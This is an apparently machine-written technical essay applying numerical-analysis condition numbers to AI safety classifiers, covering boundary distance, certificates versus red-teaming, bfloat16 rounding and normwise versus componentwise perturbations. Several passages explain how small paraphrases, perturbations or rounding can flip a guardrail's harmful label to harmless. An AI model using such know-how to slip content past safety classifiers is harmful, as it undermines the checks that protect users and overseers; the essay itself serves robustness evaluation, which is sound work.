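# Condition numbers as a measure of how fragile a model's safety decisions are

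## Condition numbers and safety classifiers

A condition number measures how much the answer to a problem can change when the problem's data change slightly. Numerical analysts, who study how to compute with rounded numbers, have used condition numbers since the 1940s, mostly for systems of equations. Condition numbers can also measure how fragile a safety classifier's decisions are. Companies that run AI chatbots screen traffic with these classifiers, which are models that label text as, for example, harmful or harmless. The condition number for an input is the size of the input divided by the size of the smallest change that flips its label. If the condition number is 1,000, a change one-thousandth the size of the input is enough to flip the label.

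A safety classifier's label can change when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often this happens in six guardrail classifiers, which screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. The flip rate was 36% to 75%, depending on the classifier, for texts confidently rated unsafe, and below 1% for texts confidently rated safe. Several of the high figures are round numbers (50%, 60%, 75%), which probably means that few texts fell in the unsafe groups, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, paraphrasing did change some confident labels. A flip rate also covers only the rewordings that were tried, and doesn't measure how close the other labels came to changing.

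### From text to label

A classifier built on a neural network first turns the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them. The vector at an inner layer of the network is a hidden state. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, give the last stretch, from hidden state to score, as a short formula:

score = σ(wᵀx + b)

The classifier multiplies each entry of the hidden state x by its weight in the list w, sums the products and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier labels the text harmful if the score exceeds a threshold τ, and harmless otherwise.

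*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe, which applies the same formula to hidden states that a language model has already computed while producing a response. This saves much of the computation that a separate classifier would need. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a score above τ can trigger a countermeasure against misuse in place of the normal reply. The researchers pick τ on a set of validation examples by minimizing a weighted combination of how often harmless texts are flagged and how often harmful texts are missed, so the threshold reflects a judgment about which error is worse. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another.

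Two numbers are enough to show how the remaining terms fit together. Let the hidden state be x = (3, 4), the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), the constant b = −4.5 and the threshold τ = 0.5. The total is 1.8 + 3.2 − 4.5 = 0.5, the score is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the label is harmful. The margin is the gap between the score and the threshold, here 0.12. (With several classes the network computes a score for each, and the margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up.)

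A perturbation is a change that an attacker, or plain noise, adds to x. Comparing the sizes of perturbations requires a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, so x = (3, 4) has size √(3² + 4²) = 5. The maximum norm takes the largest entry, ignoring signs, and gives 4. The decision boundary, written Σ, is the set of inputs at which the label is tied. In the example it is the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 4.5, where the score is exactly 0.5. The point on that line nearest to x is (2.7, 3.6), at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. This distance, called the boundary distance Δ(x), is a tenth of the size of x, so the condition number is 10.

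Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the line and the nearest point on it unchanged, but raises the total to 5 and the score from 0.62 to 0.993. The label is no more secure, because the same perturbation still reverses it, though someone who saw only the scores would think it was much more secure. A margin is a gap between outputs, and converting it into a distance between inputs also requires knowing how fast the score can change as the input moves.

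In the toy case, the boundary is a straight line, and finding the nearest point takes one line of arithmetic. A real classifier has many nonlinear layers between the text and the label, which bend the boundary into a surface with no formula for its nearest point. Evaluators can still bound the distance from above and below. Any perturbation that flips the label gives an upper bound. If one of size 0.7 works, the boundary distance is at most 0.7. A failed search gives no bound. Kezins and colleagues make this objection to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weak points, because it rules out only the attacks that the testers tried. A lower bound on the boundary distance needs a proof, and a proved lower bound is called a certificate, or certified radius. With a certificate of 0.3, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can flip the label, even one nobody has thought of.

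Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, define the condition number of a neural network classifier as ‖x‖/Δ(x) and note that it measures a label's stability whether or not the label is correct. In an independent test set, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. If a wrongly flagged prompt lies far from the boundary, its condition number is low, and a certificate would prove only that the wrong label is robust.

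### The classical condition number

Engineers complained of "ill-conditioned" equations before anyone had a number to measure the problem. In *Who Invented the Matrix Condition Number?* (2019), the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham cites a 1933 paper by Mallock on an electrical calculating machine that whistled sharply when it could not reach a solution to such equations. Higham traces the term "condition number" to Alan Turing's *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948).

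Turing began with a harmless pair of equations:

1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7
−0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2

He then replaced the first equation with the sum of the second and one-hundredth of the first, which is −0.786x + 1.709y = −1.173. The new pair has the same solution as the old one, roughly x = 1.83 and y = 0.15. But rounding the new equation to two decimals changes the solution to x = 2.52 and y = 0.48. The rounding changes x by 38%, even though it changes no coefficient by more than about half a percent. This happens because the new pair describes nearly parallel lines, so a slight tilt of one moves their crossing point a long way.

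Percentages are the right currency for such comparisons. Diniz (2017), in *Condition number and matrices*, points out that the size of an error alone carries little information, and divides it by the size of the quantity it affects. The quotient is the relative error. For a problem f, an input x and a small change h, the classical condition number is the worst-case ratio of relative output error to relative input error:

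cond(f, x) = the largest value of (‖f(x + h) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖) ÷ (‖h‖ / ‖x‖)

in the limit as the permitted size of h shrinks to zero. At a value of 0.1, the output error is at most about a tenth of a small input error. At 100 it can be a hundred times as large.

The condition number of an invertible matrix A is κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. As Higham explains in *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), a small relative change ε in A can change A⁻¹ by a relative amount of up to about κ(A)ε. The condition number also determines how strongly small errors in A and b can affect the solution u of the linear system Au = b.

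The matrix A = diag(1, 0.01) has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It leaves the first coordinate of a vector unchanged and divides the second by 100, so ‖A‖ = 1. Its inverse, diag(1, 100), stretches vectors by up to 100, so ‖A⁻¹‖ = 100 and the condition number is 1 × 100 = 100. For b = (1, 0), the solution of Au = b is u = (1, 0). If an error changes b to (1, 0.01), a relative change of 1%, the solution becomes (1, 1), and the error in it is as large as the original solution. The condition number describes the worst case, and a particular error may be magnified far less. For b = (0, 1), the solution is (0, 100), and the same error of 0.01 moves it to (0, 101), a change of only 1%.

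### Distance to the nearest breakdown

A matrix without an inverse is singular. It sends some nonzero vector to zero, so a linear system with that matrix has either no solution or infinitely many. Subtracting 0.01 from the lower entry of A = diag(1, 0.01) gives the singular matrix diag(1, 0). This change has norm 0.01. No smaller change makes A singular, because A maps every vector of length 1 to a vector of length at least 0.01, and a smaller change shifts that result by less than 0.01, which is too little to bring it to zero. The distance from A to the nearest singular matrix is therefore 0.01. Since ‖A‖ = 1, the relative distance is 1/100, the inverse of the condition number.

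This holds for every invertible matrix, by the condition number theorem:

κ(A) = ‖A‖ / dist(A, singular matrices)

Diniz's proof generalizes the example. The inverse stretches some vector by the full factor ‖A⁻¹‖, so A maps some unit vector to a vector of length 1/‖A⁻¹‖ and maps no unit vector to a shorter one. A change to A with a smaller norm than 1/‖A⁻¹‖ cannot reduce any of these outputs to zero, but a change of exactly that norm can cancel the shortest. The distance from A to the nearest singular matrix is therefore 1/‖A⁻¹‖, and dividing ‖A‖ by this distance gives the condition number, ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖. The condition number thus depends on how large the distance is relative to the matrix. The matrix diag(0.01, 0.01) also lies 0.01 away from the nearest singular one, but its condition number is 1 because making it singular takes a change as large as the matrix itself.

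Demmel (1987), in *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem*, found similar links for eigenvalues, zeros of polynomials and a design problem in control engineering. An ill-posed problem is one whose condition number κ is infinite, such as inverting a singular matrix. In each case, the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem is proportional to 1/κ, or at least bounded in terms of it. Demmel explains this distance through local sensitivity, meaning how fast κ grows as the data change. The norm of κ's gradient is at least mκ², at most Mκ², or both, for some constants m and M. By the chain rule, the norm of the gradient of 1/κ is then at least m, at most M, or both. If it is at most M, 1/κ falls by no more than M per unit of distance, so the nearest ill-posed problem is at least 1/(Mκ) away. If it is at least m, some change in the data always reduces 1/κ at a rate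 of m or more, so the nearest ill-posed problem is at most 1/(mκ) away.

The result depends on how one measures a change. Multiplying the second equation of the example by 100 turns diag(1, 0.01) into the identity matrix, which has condition number 1. Turing discussed a similar case and held that a matrix remains ill-conditioned until somebody notices the remedy and applies it. Errors can also be measured as a percentage of each entry. A 1% error in each diagonal entry then changes the solution by only about 1%, since the zeros stay zero. The formula no longer holds for entry-by-entry changes. Rump (1997), in *Bounds for the Componentwise Distance to the Nearest Singular Matrix*, sees no hope of a similar one, because finding the distance to the nearest singular matrix is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method. A condition number is therefore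 incomplete without its norm and the set of permitted changes.

### Bad problems and bad methods

A poor answer can come from the problem or from the algorithm. Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) distinguishes conditioning, which is a property of the problem, from stability, which is a property of the algorithm. The backward error of a computed answer is the smallest relative change to the input that would make the answer exactly right. An algorithm is backward stable if this error is always no larger than about the level of rounding. The relative error of its answers is then at most roughly the condition number κ times the backward error. On a computer that carries 16 digits, a backward stable algorithm can be expected to get about 14 of them right when κ = 100, but it may get none right when κ = 10¹⁶.

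For a safety classifier, the problem is the function from inputs to labels that the trained network defines. The algorithms are the program that evaluates the network and any search an evaluator runs for the nearest boundary point. Suppose the boundary is at a distance of 0.5, but a weak search finds no label change within a distance of 2. The search has missed the nearest boundary point, and the label is as fragile as it was before. A better program also doesn't help with inputs on the boundary itself. Cucker (2014), in *A Theory of Complexity, Condition and Roundoff*, calls inputs on the border between two answers ill-posed because no finite-precision computation can be relied on to get them right.

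### The steps from matrix to prompt

To apply condition numbers to prompts instead of matrices, an evaluator first has to define the quantity. The classical ratio of output change to input change is of little use for a label, which either stays the same or flips, so the definition starts from the distance to the decision boundary. The evaluator then chooses what may change (the words of the prompt, the vectors that encode them or a hidden state deeper in the network) and which norm measures the change. Both choices are needed before the evaluator can estimate the distance, by searching for small perturbations that flip the label, or certify it, by proving that none exists below a certain size.

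A deployed classifier handles many inputs with different condition numbers, so the evaluator has to summarize them, for instance by the share of inputs whose condition number exceeds a given value. The evaluator also has to judge whether the perturbations within the certified distance resemble anything an attacker or an ordinary user would do to a prompt, and whether the label was correct in the first place.

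## Defining the condition number of a yes-or-no decision

A safety classifier can receive infinitely many inputs but returns one of a few labels. Cucker calls such tasks finite-valued problems. The classical condition number, the worst-case ratio of relative output error to relative input error, does not work for any of them.

Let each input be a pair of numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), with the score

F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

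The classifier labels x harmful if F(x) is positive and harmless otherwise, so the decision boundary Σ is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The score increases fastest in the direction (3, 4), by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, so the boundary distance is Δ(x) = |F(x)|/5. The input (3, 4) has a score of 20 and is 4 units from the line, while (1, 0.6) has a score of 0.4 and is only 0.08 units away. The classifier labels both harmful, but a perturbation fifty times smaller can flip the second label.

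### Why the classical ratio fails for labels

To compute the ratio, let 1 stand for harmless and 2 for harmful. At (1, 0.6), no perturbation shorter than 0.08 changes the label, so the output error is zero for small perturbations. The classical definition takes the limit as the permitted perturbation shrinks, so the condition number is 0. It is also 0 at (3, 4) and at a point one-billionth of a unit from the line. On the line itself, an arbitrarily small perturbation can flip the label from 1 to 2, a relative output error of 1. Dividing this by a relative input error of 0.01 gives 100, dividing it by 0.0001 gives 10,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the input error shrinks.

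Cucker points out that the classical condition number of every finite-valued problem is likewise 0 off the boundary and infinite on it. An evaluator could use it to detect exact ties, but not to tell a near-tie from a decision far from the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) similarly calls the Lipschitz constant, another standard measure of sensitivity, ill-defined for classifiers with discrete outputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close while their labels stay a full step apart, so no finite factor is large enough.

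### Renegar's remedy

Jim Renegar, who works on optimization, met the problem in linear programming, the search for the best solution that satisfies a list of linear constraints. One must first know whether any solution exists, which is a yes-or-no question. Suppose a factory has orders for 100 tonnes and capacity for 101, so the answer is yes. If orders rise by half a tonne and capacity falls by half a tonne, the two are equal, and any further rise in orders or fall in capacity changes the answer to no. *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms* gives Renegar's definition of an ill-posed program as one that arbitrarily small changes can make either feasible, meaning that a solution exists, or infeasible.

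Renegar defined the condition number of such a problem through its distance from the ill-posed ones. Amelunxen and Bürgisser (2011), in *A coordinate-free condition number for convex programming*, write it as

R(A) = ‖A‖ / d(A, Σ)

where the matrix A holds the data and d(A, Σ) is the distance to the nearest ill-posed matrix. They also give its inverse a direct meaning. If 1/R(A) = 0.01, then no change smaller than 1% of the size of A can alter the answer, and 0.01 is the largest number for which this holds. In the factory example, if only the two figures may change, the data have size √(100² + 101²) ≈ 142 and the nearest tie is about 0.71 away, so the condition number is about 200. A change of half a percent is enough to reach the tie.

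For matrix inversion, the condition number is defined separately, and its link to distance is a theorem. Renegar made this link the definition, which avoids a difficulty, since the link does not hold for every problem. *Ill-Conditionedness Needs Not Be Componentwise Near to Ill-Posedness for Least Squares Problems* (Rump, 1999) studies systems with more equations than unknowns, where the best answer has the smallest total squared error. It constructs examples in which a relative change in one matrix entry can affect the answer arbitrarily strongly, although no relative change of less than 100% in the entries makes the problem ill-posed. A label has no such gap between sensitivity and distance, because the output does not change until the input reaches the boundary.

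Renegar's condition number also helps predict how long a computer needs to solve a linear program. *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms* cites Renegar's proof that the number of steps one method takes grows with the logarithm of the condition number. Borderline programs take longer, but for a program of a given size, a tenfold rise in the condition number adds only a fixed number of steps.

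Other researchers have defined condition differently for yes-or-no problems, and Cucker warns that no single definition suits all of them. One of Cucker's examples is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. The condition number for one algorithm is infinite at every tie. It is also infinite at the cubic x³, because x³ has a triple zero, which is hard to compute accurately. Yet the answer at x³ is secure, since every real cubic crosses zero somewhere. A measure built to predict how much computation an algorithm needs can thus be infinite for an input whose answer no small change would alter. Cucker makes the condition number part of the definition of a decision problem, so the same question with two different condition numbers counts as two problems. Renegar's distance directly fits the main concern for a safety classifier, which is whether someone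 can flip the label.

### The condition number of a classifier

Lezeau and Lotz apply Renegar's idea to neural network classifiers with the condition number C(x) = ‖x‖/Δ(x), measuring distances in the Euclidean norm. With several classes, Σ is the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest score. The yes-or-no example fits this form if the harmful class gets the score F(x) and the harmless class always gets 0.

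The input (3, 4) has size 5 and boundary distance 4, so C = 1.25. The input (1, 0.6) has size √1.36 ≈ 1.17 and boundary distance 0.08, so C ≈ 14.6. An attacker has to change the first input by 80% of its size to reach the boundary, but the second by less than 7%. If a classifier gives every input the same label, it has no boundary, so Lezeau and Lotz set the distance to infinity and the condition number to 0.

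C(x) is the largest value of the classical ratio over perturbations h of every size, if a flipped label counts as an output error of 1 and an unchanged label as 0. A perturbation that leaves the label unchanged gives a ratio of 0, and one that flips it gives 1 ÷ (‖h‖/‖x‖) = ‖x‖/‖h‖. This is largest for the shortest perturbation that flips the label, so the maximum is ‖x‖/Δ(x). The classical definition fails for labels only because it lets h shrink to zero, which excludes every perturbation large enough to flip the label.

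An evaluator might instead apply the classical definition to the score F, which does vary smoothly. This gives ‖∇F(x)‖‖x‖/|F(x)|, where ∇F is the gradient of F. In the example, this is 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 at (3, 4) and about 14.6 at (1, 0.6), the same values as C. But the agreement depends on how the score is written. Replacing F with F³ keeps every label the same, because a cube has the same sign as the original number, so the boundary and both values of C don't change. The classical condition number of the score, however, triples to 3.75 and about 43.7. C depends only on where the labels change, so two classifiers that agree on every input have the same C even if they compute their scores differently.

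Lezeau and Lotz also define a local condition number, which measures an input's size from a chosen reference point p instead of the origin:

C_p(x) = ‖x − p‖ / Δ(x)

With p = (1, 0), the input (1, 0.6) has size 0.6 and C_p = 7.5. The boundary distance is still 0.08, but size is now measured from p. The local version suits an evaluator who draws random inputs around a fixed center, and Lezeau and Lotz use it to bound how often large condition numbers occur. C also depends on the choice of origin. The origin itself has C = 0 because its size is 0, even though it is only 1 unit from the line.

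Both numbers describe the worst direction. For perturbations not chosen by an adversary, Lezeau and Lotz suggest a weak condition number, which excludes a small share δ of the most dangerous directions. It is based on the quotient of ‖x‖ and the distance from x to a tie in a random direction. The weak condition number is the value that this quotient exceeds in no more than a share δ of directions. When the boundary is flat, the quotient equals C(x) times the cosine of the angle between the direction and the shortest route to the boundary, or 0 if the direction leads away from the boundary. In two dimensions with δ = 10%, the weak condition number at (3, 4) is 1.19, only slightly less than C = 1.25. For a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions, it is only about a fiftieth of C, because almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest route. Random noise can therefore be fifty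 times as large as the smallest perturbation that flips the label and still leave the label unchanged.

### When the nearest tie is the nearest flip

Lezeau and Lotz measure the distance to a tie, while an attacker needs a different label. The two distances agree only if two conditions hold. The first is that no perturbation shorter than Δ(x) changes the label, which is true for any continuous scores. On the way from x to an input with another label, the leading class loses its lead, and at that moment two classes tie. Every path to another label therefore passes through Σ and is at least Δ(x) long.

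The second assumption is that another label lies just beyond the nearest tie, and this can fail. Suppose the score is −F², which is zero on the line and negative everywhere else. Because the score is never positive, the classifier labels every input harmless. The two classes still tie on the line, so the formula gives C = 1.25 at (3, 4), although no perturbation can flip the label.

Lezeau and Lotz exclude such cases by assuming that 0 is a regular value of the difference between any two scores. This means that wherever the difference is zero, its gradient is not. The difference then has a definite slope at every tie, so it's positive on one side and negative on the other. With several classes, the nearest tie might involve two classes other than the current label, but by the time they are tied for first place the current label has already lost its lead, so the straight line from x has met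 the current label's own boundary on the way. Under the assumption, Δ(x) is thus the smallest label-changing perturbation. (Strictly, it is the limit of such perturbations, since a label that wins ties changes only just beyond the boundary.)

The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. The cubed score violates it, because the gradient of F³ is 3F²∇F, which is zero on the whole line, but the label still flips across the line. For a smooth score, Sard's theorem guarantees that the assumption holds at almost every threshold, so a tiny shift in the threshold is normally enough to restore it. Where the assumption fails, Δ(x) is still a valid lower bound on the smallest flip, so C can only overstate a label's fragility.

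### From slopes to distances

If a score is linear, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by its slope. If the slope varies, bounds on the slope still give bounds on the distance. Demmel bounds the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem in this way. The reciprocal of the condition number, 1/κ, is zero at ill-posed inputs, and if its slope elsewhere stays between m and M, the distance lies between 1/(Mκ) and 1/(mκ). The same reasoning applies to a classifier's score, which is zero on the decision boundary.

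The score s(t) = t + 0.5 sin t on the number line shows how tight the two bounds are when the slope varies. It is zero only at t = 0, and its slope is between 0.5 and 1.5. At t = 2 the score is about 2.45, so the distance to the boundary is at least 2.45/1.5 ≈ 1.6 and at most 2.45/0.5 ≈ 4.9. The true distance is 2.

The lower bound requires only a function that vanishes on Σ and a limit on how fast it can grow. The function can be a condition number or a classifier's score, and it can have flat stretches. The upper bound also requires the function to keep falling at some minimum rate m > 0 all the way to the boundary, and a neural network's score can level off long before it gets there. For example, the cubed score has slope 15F², which shrinks to zero near the line, so no positive m exists and the upper bound doesn't apply. The lower bound still holds. Between (3, 4) and the line the slope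 is at most 15 × 20² = 6,000, so the distance is at least 8,000/6,000 ≈ 1.3. This bound is correct but looser than before cubing, since the true distance is still 4.

If the input moves by some amount, its distance to the boundary Σ changes by no more than that amount, so a lower bound on the distance at one input also gives a lower bound at nearby inputs. The condition number C can change much more sharply. A step of 0.04 towards the line hardly affects C at (3, 4), but at (1, 0.6) the same step halves the boundary distance and raises C from 14.6 to about 28. An evaluator therefore needs to know the input more accurately to estimate C when the label is more fragile.

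### What the condition number means for precision

Computers that run neural networks round their numbers heavily, often to a format called bfloat16. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) explains that this format stores each number in 16 bits, of which 8 set the scale. Another 7 store significant digits, and an implied leading bit brings the precision to 8 bits, or about three decimal digits. Rounding a number to the nearest bfloat16 value changes it by a relative amount of at most u = 2⁻⁸ = 1/256, the format's unit roundoff.

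This gives C a practical reading. Rounding replaces each entry xᵢ of the input by xᵢ(1 + δᵢ), where δᵢ is at most 1/256 in size. The Euclidean size of the total change is

√(δ₁²x₁² + … + δₙ²xₙ²) ≤ ‖x‖/256

If C(x) is below 256, the boundary distance ‖x‖/C(x) is greater than ‖x‖/256. Rounding moves the input by at most ‖x‖/256, so it cannot by itself flip the label, provided no entry is too large or too close to zero for the format. Some systems cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, which doubles the maximum error and lowers the limit on C(x) to 128.

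At (1, 0.6), where C ≈ 14.6, bfloat16 stores the 1 exactly and rounds 0.6 to 0.6015625, an error of about a fiftieth of the distance to the boundary. The input (1.003, 0.499) is much closer to the boundary, with a score of 0.005 and C ≈ 1,120. Bfloat16 rounds it to (1, 0.498046875), which has a score of about −0.008, so the label flips from harmful to harmless. A condition number above 256 makes such a flip possible but not certain. The input (1, 0.50390625) has C ≈ 358, but its label stays the same because bfloat16 stores both entries exactly.

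More generally, a format with p significant bits has a unit roundoff of 2⁻ᵖ and is safe for this purpose if C is below 2ᵖ. Four bits are enough for (1, 0.6). With 11 significant bits, fp16 is safe for condition numbers below 2,048, and fp32, with 24, is safe below about 16.8 million. Cucker builds a theory of computational complexity on the same relation. He defines the size of an input as its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its condition number, rounded up, so an ill-posed input has infinite size.

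The program that computes the score also rounds at every step, which the limit of 256 doesn't account for. If the program's backward error can reach ten times the unit roundoff, the label is safe only when C is below about 26. Cucker notes that the backward error can't always be bounded.

Rounding inside a model can change its output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same language models on the same prompts in bfloat16 and in fp16. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so each choice was a finite-valued decision with tens of thousands of possible answers. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different outputs. These figures overstate how fragile a single decision is, because an output contains many tokens and changing one can change all the tokens after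 it. In a test on 100 math problems, 59 outputs diverged. At the token where they diverged, the median gap between the two highest scores was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 for matched prompts whose outputs agreed.

In 30 of the 59 cases the gap was exactly zero in bfloat16. Exact ties are very rare with real numbers, but bfloat16 has only about 65,000 values, and those near 20 are 0.125 apart, so two slightly different scores can easily round to the same number. Du and colleagues found that hidden states accumulated about as much rounding error in prompts whose outputs agreed as in those whose outputs diverged, and that the outcome depended mainly on the margin. Recomputing the last layer in fp32 when the margin was below 0.001, at about 1% of tokens, raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip. The benefit disappeared when the system processed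 eight or more prompts at once. The experiment tested token choices, not safety labels, but a guardrail classifier that compares rounded scores faces the same risk when the margin is small.

### Why every classifier has a boundary

Every classifier that uses both labels has ill-posed inputs, however it is trained. In the example, (0, 0) is harmless and (3, 4) is harmful. The point halfway between them, (1.5, 2), is harmful, so the label changes somewhere between (0, 0) and (1.5, 2). The midpoint of that segment, (0.75, 1), is also harmful, and the next midpoint, (0.375, 0.5), is harmless. Each halving leaves a segment with one harmless end and one harmful end. After twenty halvings, the segment is about five-millionths of a unit long. The segments converge to a single point, (0.6, 0.8), and every neighborhood of that point contains both labels.

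The argument does not use the formula for F, so it works for any classifier on any space in which a continuous path joins a harmless input to a harmful one. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) proves the equivalent statement that a classifier on a box of real vectors is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. If a classifier is continuous, each input has a neighborhood that shares its label. The inputs with each label therefore form an open set, meaning one that contains a small ball around each of its points. A box is connected, so it cannot be split into two or more nonempty open sets that don't overlap.

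This also limits what a program can do. In one standard theory of computing with real numbers, a program reads its input to ever greater precision, and every function it can compute is continuous. A classifier that uses two labels is not computable in that sense, because the program may never read enough digits to decide about an input on the boundary. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* avoids this problem by letting the classifier return a set of labels. It can return both harmful and harmless at a tie, and a single label at all other inputs. Any version that is robust to small perturbations must return more than one label somewhere.

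*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) shows that a classifier with two labels can be stable at every input only if the input space falls into separate pieces. Prompts form such a space, because there is no halfway point between one word and another. Hidden states and the vectors that encode words lie in a continuous, connected space, so there the classifier must have a boundary where it is unstable.

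Turnbull and Čevora consider a boundary acceptable if few inputs lie close to it. They argue that the share of images near the boundary shrinks to zero as the resolution rises, because a ball of fixed radius fills a vanishing fraction of a high-dimensional space. But a boundary is much larger than a ball. If a classifier splits the unit cube down the middle, 2% of the cube lies within 0.01 of the boundary in any number of dimensions. The share of fragile inputs therefore depends on the shape of the boundary and on where the inputs fall, and high dimension alone doesn't make it small.

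Adding a third answer to a yes-or-no decision replaces one boundary with two. A guardrail that sends doubtful prompts to a human reviewer has one boundary between "harmless" and "review" and another between "review" and "harmful". A small perturbation can still move a prompt across either boundary, but changing the answer directly from "harmful" to "harmless" takes a larger one.

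## Choosing what may change and how to measure the change

The same label can have several boundary distances, depending on what the evaluator perturbs. A language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt, then turns the embeddings into hidden states. An evaluator can perturb the text, the embeddings, the hidden states or the model's weights. The resulting distances come in different units, such as words, Euclidean lengths or percentages, and can't be converted into one another. The right choice depends on the threat, since rewording a prompt changes the text and compressing a model changes the weights.

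### Size depends on the origin

The condition number C(x) = ‖x‖/Δ(x) divides an input's size by its boundary distance. The boundary distance Δ(x) is measured between two inputs, but the size ‖x‖ is measured from the origin, which may have no special meaning.

In the running example, the score is F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the input (3, 4) is 4 units from the boundary, with C = 1.25. Suppose a programmer adds 100 to both coordinates of every input and changes the score to 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 705, so that every label stays the same. The input is now (103, 104). It is still 4 units from the boundary, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. But the input's size has risen from 5 to about 146.4, which raises C from 1.25 to about 36.6. Such shifts are routine, since some image programs subtract the average brightness before classifying and others don't.

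Absolute distance is better to report when the size of the perturbation doesn't depend on the size of the input. For example, a camera sensor may add about the same noise to a dark picture as to a bright one. C is better for errors that grow with the input, such as rounding errors.

The local condition number of Lezeau and Lotz, C_p(x) = ‖x − p‖/Δ(x), suits data with a natural center p, such as the average hidden state. Suppose the hidden states all lie about 100 units from the origin but within 5 units of their average. A state 1 unit from the boundary has C ≈ 100, so a change of 1% of its size can reach the boundary. Measured from the average, C_p is at most 5, and the same change is at least a fifth of the state's distance from the center. C_p is more informative here because the 100 units that all the states share do not distinguish one prompt from another. Shifting every input by the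 same amount also shifts the center, so C_p stays the same. An evaluator who reports C_p has to report p as well.

### Pixels, and percentages of pixels

Pixels are the simplest case because every point in pixel space is a valid image (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024, *NLP Verification*). Perturbing pixels models sensor noise or an attacker who edits the image file, but it models movement poorly. In a row of three pixels, (0, 1, 0) is a bright dot in the middle. Moving the dot one place to the right gives (0, 0, 1), a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the original image, which itself has a norm of only 1. Halving the dot's brightness is a change of only 0.5, though a viewer might find it just as noticeable.

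The Euclidean norm gives a normwise measure, which limits only the total size of the change. A componentwise measure limits the change to each entry, usually to a percentage of that entry. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, compared the two on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. (This is Desmond Higham, not the Nicholas Higham cited earlier.) Their normwise attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and it leaves smudges on the blank background. Their componentwise attack changes only the ink, as a blotchy pen might, because a blank pixel has the value zero and any percentage of zero is zero.

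The choice also affected which wrong label was nearest. Across 1,000 attacked images, the nearest wrong label for a 9 was most often 7 under the normwise attack (42% of cases) and 4 under the componentwise attack (63%). A componentwise attack can fade the ink, and a 9 with the top of its loop faded looks like an open-topped 4.

For a linear score, changing every entry by a fraction ε of itself moves the score by at most ε(|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂|), so the score can reach zero only when ε is at least |F(x)| / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂|). This ratio is the componentwise distance, and its inverse is the componentwise condition number. At (3, 4), the sum is 9 + 16 = 25 and the distance is 20/25 = 0.8, so the condition number is again 1.25.

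The two numbers can also differ widely. For example, an image with one bright pixel and one dark one, x = (1, 0), has a score of 0.5 under the formula x₁ − 100x₂ − 0.5. Brightening the dark pixel by 0.005 brings the score to zero, so C is about 200. Under percentage changes, the dark pixel stays at zero and the bright one must lose half its value to bring the score to zero, so the componentwise condition number is 2. The relevant figure is 200 for sensor noise, which also affects dark pixels, and 2 for componentwise changes such as uneven ink or rounding to bfloat16.

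Each measure is immune to some changes of coordinates and not to others. For the running example at (3, 4), with p = (1, 0) moving along with the inputs, the values are:

| Change of coordinates | Δ(x) | C(x) | C_p(x) | Componentwise condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Add 100 to both coordinates | 4 | 36.6 | 1.12 | 36.25 |
| Multiply both by 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
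| Multiply only the second by 100 | 6.67 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 1.25 |

The last row matters when the entries have different units or very different typical sizes, because Euclidean length then mostly reflects the largest entries. Only the componentwise measure is unaffected.

Beerens and Higham also found that the classical condition number of the scores only weakly predicts how large an attack has to be. Its correlation with the size of the successful perturbation was −0.52 for normwise changes and about −0.33 for componentwise ones. They suggest that the componentwise correlation was weaker because those perturbations were larger, which makes a measure based on local slopes less accurate.

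### Rump's counterexample

For matrices, the gap between normwise and componentwise distance can be as large as one likes. Rump gives the example

1  e  0
0  1  1
1  0  e

where e is a small positive number. Replacing both copies of e with zero makes the matrix singular, and normwise this is a tiny change. In percentage terms it is a change of 100%, and no smaller one is enough. The determinant, which is zero only for singular matrices, is here a sum of two products, each equal to e. A relative change of less than 100% in the entries leaves both products positive, so their sum can't be zero. Inverting this matrix is therefore ill-conditioned normwise and well-conditioned componentwise.

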